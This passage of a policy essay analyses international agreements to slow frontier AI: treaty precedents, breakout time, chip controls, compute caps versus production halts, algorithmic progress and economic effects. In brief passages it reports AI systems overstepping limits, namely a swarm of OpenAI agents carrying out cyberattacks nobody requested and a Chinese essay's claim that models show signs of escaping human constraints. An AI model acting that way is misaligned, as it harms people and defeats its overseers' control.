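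Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder still. In laboratory games that Barrett ran with the economist Astrid Dannenberg, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players knew exactly how much was enough, most groups paid it. When they knew only that it lay within a wide range, they contributed too little and nearly always failed. A treaty threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP gives governments a number to agree on, but it doesn't remove this uncertainty, because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model.

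### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, gases used in fridges and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop buying these gases from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to those countries. They also restricted imports of products containing the gases, so a country that stayed out risked losing export markets as well as supplies. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

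Barrett gives these trade measures much of the credit. The threat was believable because the ban also protected members. Without it, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFC products back to members. Once most trading nations had joined, staying out was expensive, and the treaty had turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where each country wanted to be a member because the others were.

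A halt to AI-chip production could use the same method. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders would cost members nothing extra, because they would already have stopped making them. Under a training cap, chipmakers would still be selling AI chips to other members, so they would lose income from every customer they refused and would press for exceptions. In either case, the threat would work only once the countries that control the chokepoints had joined.

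MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside its agreement. Otherwise companies in those countries could undercut companies that had to pay for safety and monitoring, which would then lobby their governments to stay out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and rich founding members would pay most of the early monitoring costs. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over those costs, which are large relative to their economies, but it says most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

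Trade measures can bring in South Korea or the Gulf states, but they are much less likely to compel the United States or China, which are each other's main concern. CFCs were also easier to give up than compute, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and no army needed the gases to keep up with a rival. Cheating was easier to detect as well, because air samples can reveal CFC emissions but not a hidden data centre. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that somebody was releasing a banned CFC. Others later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

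### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer match, since it limited the most important weapon of the day among rivals who expected they might fight. It allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller ones for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries stopped building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

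Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest navy in its own waters. Japan also could not have won a building race against American shipyards. The treaty had no inspectors and little need for them, because a battleship took years to build in a dockyard that foreign attachés could watch.

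The battleship limits largely held for more than a decade, but the navies competed by building powerful cruisers instead, which the treaty limited in size but not in number until a 1930 treaty capped those too. The equivalent for AI would be developing better algorithms, or designing chips to fall just outside the agreement's definition. Meanwhile, Japanese officers came to see the ratio as a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it secretly began building the *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old size limit.

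This history suggests that a state will not accept permanent second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) likewise expect Beijing to refuse any slowdown that keeps it permanently behind. A training cap has an advantage here because it would set the same FLOP limit for everyone. Beijing would be less likely to accept a freeze on chips, which would preserve an American lead in computing power of seven or nine to one. Removing the chips altogether would leave both countries with none, but the United States would give up much more.

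The *Yamato* did not enter service until the end of 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. The other powers had time to lay down ships of their own.

### Breakout time

A state's breakout time is how long it would need to reach the forbidden capability after abandoning an agreement. If breakout time is long, other members can discover the breach and respond before the state gains that capability, and a government that knows this has less reason to break the agreement. If it is short, every member has to worry about being the last to react.

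MIRI would keep AI chips running in monitored data centres, so it accepts a short breakout time. Removing the chips would lengthen that time, and removing the chip factories would lengthen it much further. The times below are rough estimates of how long a state would take to reach a large training run, not superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to build.

| What the agreement leaves in place | What a state would have to do | Rough breakout time |
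|---|---|---|
| Monitored AI chips | Expel the inspectors and start training | 3 to 7 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 H100s; 2 to 4 weeks to reach 10²⁶ |
| Chip factories, but no AI chips | Make new chips and install them | Six months to two years |
| Neither chips nor advanced factories | Rebuild the supply chain, then make chips | A decade or more |

The middle estimate allows about three months for an advanced wafer to pass through the factory, and more time for memory, assembly and installation. A large new data centre takes about two years. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives the last estimate, which is for a country that has to reproduce the whole supply chain. That estimate could be too long for a country whose engineers had done the work before and kept their notes. It also depends on dismantling China's separate supply chain and the firms that make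 chipmaking machines, as well as TSMC. Anyone who had hidden a stock of chips would not have to wait.

Breakout time can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that can advance in secret. In the model, the follower learns from its own research and from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower catches up, it has less left to copy. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, which is mildly reassuring for the United States.

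But if the world's stock of compute keeps growing, the follower's secret project needs less and less time to reach the point where the leader stopped. The others then have less time to respond, so they have to monitor more closely. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country no more than the country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until almost the end of month 19. If both countries use the pause for equal and verified safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, and if monitoring costs half as much, until nearly month 32.

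The exact number of months depends on Gan's inputs, but the direction of the result should hold whenever compute keeps growing during a pause. This is a strong argument for limiting chip production as well as training.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A lets the amount of compute grow and relies on a different safeguard. In its scenario, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China puts its own in Canada. If the agreement fails, each country destroys its own machines as it leaves so that the other can't seize them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Both sides then fall back on smaller reserves of stored chips, in proportion to their strength before the deal.

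The odd locations are chosen so that neither country can defend its own data centres. If a country kept them at home, it might hope to defend them and carry on alone, and its rival might have to bomb them. A country that cannot defend its data centres has every reason to destroy the machines itself, so neither would gain much by leaving the agreement.

The arrangement is meant for countries that don't trust each other, but setting it up would take unusual trust. Each country would have to place its most valuable industry within the other's reach, and Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host it. An owner might also hesitate to destroy hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or might destroy it over a false alarm. Chips already inside each country when the deal began would stay there, though at recent growth rates they would soon be a minority.

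One of Plan A's writers estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and a chance of around 20 per cent that a secret project would overtake the deal or be on course to do so. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that governments should prepare for an open collapse at least as carefully as for cheating.

A gentler version would let the parties hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any party could stop the hardware by withholding its key. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, hopes for such a system but assumes it will not exist in time. He instead recommends halting development for a fixed term, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming it. States could withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed term should be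 easier to agree to than an indefinite halt, though a state that expected the term to end soon might spend it preparing to race.

### Chip controls and the offer to lift them

The United States already puts pressure on China through export controls, which the Commerce Department tightened again on 16 November 2026. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres, requires licences for five countries where smuggling is a high risk, and limits Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories.

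Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In one, Washington makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent compute through the large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on compute rental, chip smuggling and sales of Nvidia's H200.

| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
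|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would make a large difference in 2027, but by 2030 the outcome would depend more on how well China's own chip factories did. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is an inconsistent mix of strict and loose controls.

In October, Goldstein and Salib proposed using such pressure to get a deal. Washington should be prepared to threaten to throttle China, they argue, and then drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. The throttling could take the form of chip controls, which Rhodium Group's figures suggest would, if strictly enforced, raise the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve.

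A threat works as a bargaining tool only if the other side believes that complying will end it. Many supporters of export controls want to keep them whatever China does, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordination with authoritarian governments while also asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it would still be denied the chips after making concessions. The threat may also be weakening. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200 chips because it wanted to build its own. But Bessent thought China was probably many years behind.

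Wider sanctions would come next. MIRI mentions trade restrictions, visa bans and limits on raw materials. It cites North Korea as a precedent, although sanctions did not stop the country from building nuclear weapons.

### Sabotage, force and the risk of war

If sanctions failed, MIRI's agreement would allow members to use cyberattacks against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who was credibly moving towards superintelligence. Members could then seize or disable hardware, and in extreme cases destroy it, while trying to limit other damage. A state that had legally withdrawn would still be a target if it tried to develop superintelligence.

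Some strategists think states would sabotage rivals' AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power knows that rivals will sabotage any project that threatens to make it dominant. On this view, a treaty would mainly put into writing what would trigger an attack, which might prevent some accidental wars.

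Katzke and Futerman explain why such attacks could start a war between great powers. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear weapons has to act before the superintelligence is finished. It may convince itself that a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, with cyber or conventional weapons, would not provoke nuclear retaliation. Having a non-nuclear option could make war more likely, because leaders would find it easier to order an attack. Katzke and Futerman regard this as a reason not to race. But members enforcing a treaty against a nuclear power would face the same danger, and if they held back, their threat would lose credibility.

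The case of Iran, another of MIRI's examples, is evidence for both sides. Years of sabotage slowed its nuclear programme but did not end it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Poor information would add to the risk, since a government relying on satellite images might attack a site that was only running chatbots. The shorter the breakout time, the less time it would have to check. An agreement that removed the chips and factories would give diplomats years to resolve a suspicion, which may be the best security argument for the more drastic restrictions. The danger would return if someone discovered a hidden cluster.

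How much of this risk is acceptable depends on how likely catastrophe seems without a treaty, as in the dispute over Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes. A critic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at a few per cent will think the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe.

### The politics of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and nothing they agreed limits compute. The first meeting, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the new channels for talks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful about long-term cooperation on AI.

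Distrust goes deeper than the official statements suggest. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall opinion column from the time of the summit, the writer describes telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build nuclear cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Much of the pressure for a slowdown has come from people inside American AI companies. In June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as reported in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July more than 1,300 employees, including senior staff at most of the leading Western laboratories, asked the US government to help pace AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the number at about 1,337 in his newsletter, and *Cooperating against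 Catastrophe* (2026) gives 1,386.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei had become alarmed by AI's growing role in building new AI, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He hoped these steps would gain a year or two for safety work.

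Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) more bluntly calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The November essay asks for legal speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

Beijing noticed the part of Amodei's plan about chips, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported a hostile answer from the commerce ministry within two days. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China. The accusation is convenient for Beijing, but a plan that combines joint restraint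 with a permanent American lead does resemble the naval ratio that Japan came to resent.

In Washington the main objection was the reverse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump took a similar position on 29 September, when he gathered the industry's leaders at the White House. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), his terms were that the companies press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the resulting accord accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

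The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown that month. At their Washington summit, they agreed to something smaller, a regular dialogue on what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

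At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), but China's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That commitment concerns how armies use AI and would not slow its development. The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

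Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If the leadership shares this view, China may be closer to the second table than American officials assume. But an essay doesn't commit China to anything, and the country is still building chip factories as fast as it can.

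Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone furthest in the US Congress with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The Act has not become law, but the Democrats' victory in the November elections may improve its chances of a hearing. Casar has also made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, though Trump could veto either measure.

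Polls suggest that many Americans would support some kind of limit. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute finding, which a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated, that 64 per cent think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. These questions were about a technology that nobody yet had, and people might answer differently if asked whether they would give up the AI they already use or pay more for a phone.

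## How long would limits on chips hold back AI?

Limits on chips would probably delay advanced AI by years, but they would not stop AI from improving. Developers make AI more capable by using more compute and by finding methods that need less compute for the same result, which is called algorithmic progress. An agreement that restricts only hardware would still allow algorithmic progress.

### How a fixed cap weakens

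Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger (3⁵) could today. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, it would achieve as much as a run 7,776 times larger (6⁵) could today.

| Years in force | Factor at threefold a year | Factor at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
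| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 60 million |

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft treaties' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of that. If the compute needed to train a similar model falls threefold a year, a developer could build one under the cap after a little over four years. If it falls sixfold a year, a developer could do so after about two and a half.

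Governments could lower the cap each year to compensate, as they would under Miotti's treaty. But after five years, inspectors would have to look for single chips instead of data centres. At the threefold rate, the cap would by then have to be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one efficiently used H100 could reach in seven weeks. At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to be so low that the same chip could reach it in a day and a half.

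### How fast methods are improving

The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues used comes from a 2024 study of language models. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of average progress would. Scher and colleagues worry especially about jumps like this because governments might get little warning, whereas steady progress would give them time to adjust the limits.

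Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of about sixfold. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing models of several sizes built with the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

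The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply improvements of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. They also assume that methods improve equally at every scale. If large runs benefit more than small ones, a low cap would weaken more slowly than the sixfold figure implies.

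The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. It notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on various tests.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Some Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that progress could speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, although it expects this to affect its own models more than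 most rivals'.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A would require companies to publish their methods, on the assumption that only monitored clusters would be large enough to use them dangerously. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, a hidden cluster could become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may well have used more compute.

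Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because researchers may need a great many experiments to find the methods that let one training run need little compute. In Dean and Larsen's example of how an AI company might report its computing, 64 per cent goes to research on making AI more capable and only 19 per cent to serving customers. A training cap would allow any experiment below the cap, while a production halt would limit the total hardware available for experiments. Kaplan's findings are therefore a much better argument against relying on a cap than against a halt.

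Another way to deal with better methods would be to limit what they achieve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A better method would lower a model's loss and bring it closer to the limit, even at the same FLOP count. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make a model much more capable.

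### What a freeze on hardware would gain

Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year on the researchers' scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that about 0.3 points of this would continue if training compute stopped growing, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, progress would slow by roughly half.

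Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, because researchers would have no additional chips for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that new methods come from experimental compute, so slower hardware growth holds back progress from both compute and algorithms. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on the same chips.

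In online discussions of such proposals, one participant guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, and another put it at about 90 per cent. This difference greatly affects how long limits on chips would hold back AI. The table below assumes that half of all progress comes from better methods and a freeze ends the other half completely.

| Share of algorithmic progress lost in a freeze | Speed of overall progress | Time needed for three years of normal progress |
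|---|---|---|
| None | One half | 6 years |
| Half | One quarter | 12 years |
| 90% | One twentieth | 60 years |

In early 2026 a member of the AI Futures Project checked the middle case with the group's own forecasting model. Without a freeze on compute, the model predicted AI that could fully automate coding in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. If compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, automated coding would arrive in 2039, twelve years after that date instead of three. Superintelligence would take at least another five years.

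If the freeze began in 2029 instead, automated coding would arrive only about a year late, in March 2031. A freeze stops growth but takes no chips away, so it has almost no effect at first. Based on surveys and interviews, the model assumes that ten times as much experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive. On these figures, growing compute accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort. Algorithmic progress therefore slows gradually towards 30 per cent of its normal speed, and averages about half its normal speed over the twelve years.

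The nine-year gain is probably too optimistic. AI has advanced faster in 2026 than that version of the model predicted, so a freeze in 2027 would come closer to the point when coding is automated and might gain little more time than the later freeze. The calculation also holds research compute constant, but companies could still move chips from customers to research after a production halt. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents could do about 35 training runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days at ordinary efficiency. If Google could use them all for one run, the largest runs could keep growing at their usual rate of about fivefold a year for another two years.

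Another participant in the same discussion thought that even ending all production of processors would make superhuman AI take only 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive. If it were otherwise three years away, that would add between one and six years. This participant believed the world already had enough chips to build it, and that better methods would eventually let one machine do the work of a data centre. No model supports these numbers, but they are a reason not to treat the nine-year estimate as a minimum. A third participant thought researchers would struggle to discover such methods without increasingly large models to study, which would make a freeze much more effective.

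Delaying training without slowing research gains far less time. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the delay. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

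The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several other measures. These estimates refer to different milestones and come from different versions of its model, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One company postpones pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research |
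| Companies wait 60–90 days | About 2 months to the same milestone |
| Companies spend at most 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, from January 2027 | About a year to a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of progress |
| Compute stops growing at the start of 2027 | About 9 years to automated coding |

### How long the installed chips would last

If production halted, the stock of AI chips would shrink as chips failed. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent would fail each year and half would be gone after seven years. But engineers can often fix a fault by restarting or repairing the equipment, so the real loss is probably lower. If 3 per cent failed each year, half would still be working after 23 years.

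Companies usually plan to replace servers after five or six years, long before most of them break. New chips do more work with the same electricity, which makes old ones uneconomic. If nobody made new AI chips, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. They could still buy fans, cables and power supplies, and take parts from broken machines.

Wear would do little to offset rapid algorithmic progress. If 9 per cent of chips failed in a year while methods became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could still achieve 2.7 times as much as the full stock had a year earlier. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out that gain. Wear would matter much more if the agreement also restricted research. If algorithmic progress slowed to a tenth of that rate, methods would become about 12 per cent more efficient each year, and a 9 per cent failure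 rate would nearly cancel that out.

### Would progress jump when the limits ended?

Opponents of a pause argue that it would create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and untested ideas that developers could exploit as soon as the limits ended. A longer pause would create a larger stock, which might make governments afraid to end it. PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*, an automated news summary, describes an analysis that found no clear example of a similar overhang in the history of other technologies. The lack of examples is weak reassurance, because governments have rarely held back one use of a technology while the equipment for it kept improving.

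A training cap that left chip production alone could lead to a very large jump in training compute once it ended. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP lasted five years and the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year. If the largest possible run grew in proportion, by the end of the cap it would be 32 times the size of Grok 4's, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers could go from the cap to a run 16,000 times larger within months, an increase that would take six years at the usual fivefold growth a year. Developers could also try at full scale every idea they had only been able to test on small models.

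Even so, the jump would probably not take AI beyond where it would have been without a cap, because chipmakers would have had less reason to expand and researchers would have learned less from large models. The danger is that several years of change would arrive at once, leaving less time to notice and correct problems. Combining the cap with a production halt would shrink the jump from 16,000-fold to about 500-fold. It would still be large because existing chips can do far more than the cap allows. If the agreement had also stopped research, the 500-fold jump would only bring back models like those of 2025.

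A production halt alone would build up much less unused potential, because developers would already be using the installed chips and would have applied new methods as they found them. When the halt ended, they would have to wait six months to two years for new chips. Chip manufacturing could still advance during the halt. If factories had kept improving phone processors, the first new AI chips might be several generations ahead of the old ones. Developers would benefit only as fast as factories could produce these chips, so progress would speed up over years rather than all at once.

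## What would an AI shutdown do to investment, markets and output?

An abrupt AI-compute shutdown would probably cause a recession in the United States and a deeper one in the Asian economies that make the hardware. A training cap would let people keep the AI services they already use, but share prices could still fall sharply because investors have paid for progress that AI has not yet made. The damage from either policy would depend mainly on what investors expect of AI when governments act and on how quickly money and workers could move to other industries.

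### How much money is at stake

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of this goes on data centres and the chips inside them. From July to September the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate for the big cloud companies of nearly $800 billion, including some leases and customers' advance payments. Spending of $730 billion equals about 2.3 per cent of annual US output (taken as $32 trillion) and 0.6 per cent of world output (taken as $120 trillion).

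Companies have also signed contracts for later years. By the end of October, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's owner, Alphabet, had promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year before. Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The two totals overlap, because some of the five companies are buying chips to rent to Anthropic.

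Some of the money is borrowed. Technology companies such as Meta and Google took out $182 billion in loans in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, as Bove (2026) reported in *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*. The largest companies began the boom with plenty of cash and could absorb heavy losses, but smaller ones are more fragile. In October 2026, worries about borrowing costs and AI companies' profits drove down the price of bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng.

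The total value of shares could fall by far more than a year's investment. The International Monetary Fund's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) put the value of American shares at 226 per cent of annual US output, compared with 132 per cent in 2001, after the dot-com boom.

Businesses depend less on using AI than these sums suggest. Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026 show that a quarter of US businesses use it, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 16 per cent of US employees use AI at work every day. In a McKinsey survey, only 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit. For now, more output probably depends on building AI than on using it. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) similarly projects that most of AI's boost to growth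 will come from investment in the near term and from productivity later.

### How much growth comes from AI investment?

In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of that year. This investment was 4 per cent of output but accounted for 92 per cent of growth (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). Its share of growth can be much larger than its share of output because growth is only the increase in output. For example, if an economy grows from $100 to $101 and spending on computers rises from $4.00 to $4.92, computers account for 92 per cent of the growth but less than 5 per cent of the economy.

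The US economy would still have grown without AI, however. Much of the equipment is imported. If Microsoft imports a server for $300,000, statisticians add $300,000 to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so US output does not change. Furman took out the investment without also taking out the imports. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, found that US imports of computers and related equipment rose by nearly 60 per cent in a year, partly because buyers were stocking up before tariffs. They estimated that output in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percentage point larger than if investment in data centres and related technology had followed its trend from 2011 to 2022. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) estimated that technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to annual US growth over the first three quarters.

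Without the AI boom, people would have spent some of the money on other things. Furman thought interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. He guessed, very roughly, that this growth might have replaced about half of what the boom contributed.

The boom has grown a great deal since then. In September 2025 Morgan Stanley's Lisa Shallet put the largest cloud companies' spending at nearly $400 billion a year. The four companies' plans for 2026 are about $330 billion higher, an increase worth 1 per cent of US output. If half of the increase goes on imports or sites abroad, it adds half a point to US growth. If other spending would have replaced half of that, as Furman guessed, the net contribution is a quarter of a point. The IMF expects US growth of 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world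 growth this year*). The share going abroad is only an assumption, but even if it were zero, the extra spending would account for less than half of US growth in 2026.

A restriction could reduce growth as well as end this contribution to it. If the four companies held their spending at $730 billion in 2027, that spending would add nothing to growth. If they cut it to zero, they would remove spending worth 2.3 per cent of US output, or perhaps 1.1 per cent after subtracting imports.

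US imports of AI hardware make the United States less dependent on the boom but increase the dependence of the countries that supply it. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the leading exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for early 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). By September South Korea's exports were more than 80 per cent higher than a year before. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 because AI investment is offsetting the effects of war in the Middle East on energy prices, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). An AI shutdown while oil was still expensive would remove that offset.

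### An investor's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026 an investor published a detailed model of how an AI pause would affect share prices. The investor owned AI shares and had donated to groups preparing for a pause. In the model, job losses and accidents alarm governments in late 2027, and an international agency severely limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training immediately falls by 90 per cent. AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed, and other high-performance computing slows by 15 per cent because regulators cannot perfectly separate it from AI. When the pause ends, AI advances at half the speed it would have without regulation.

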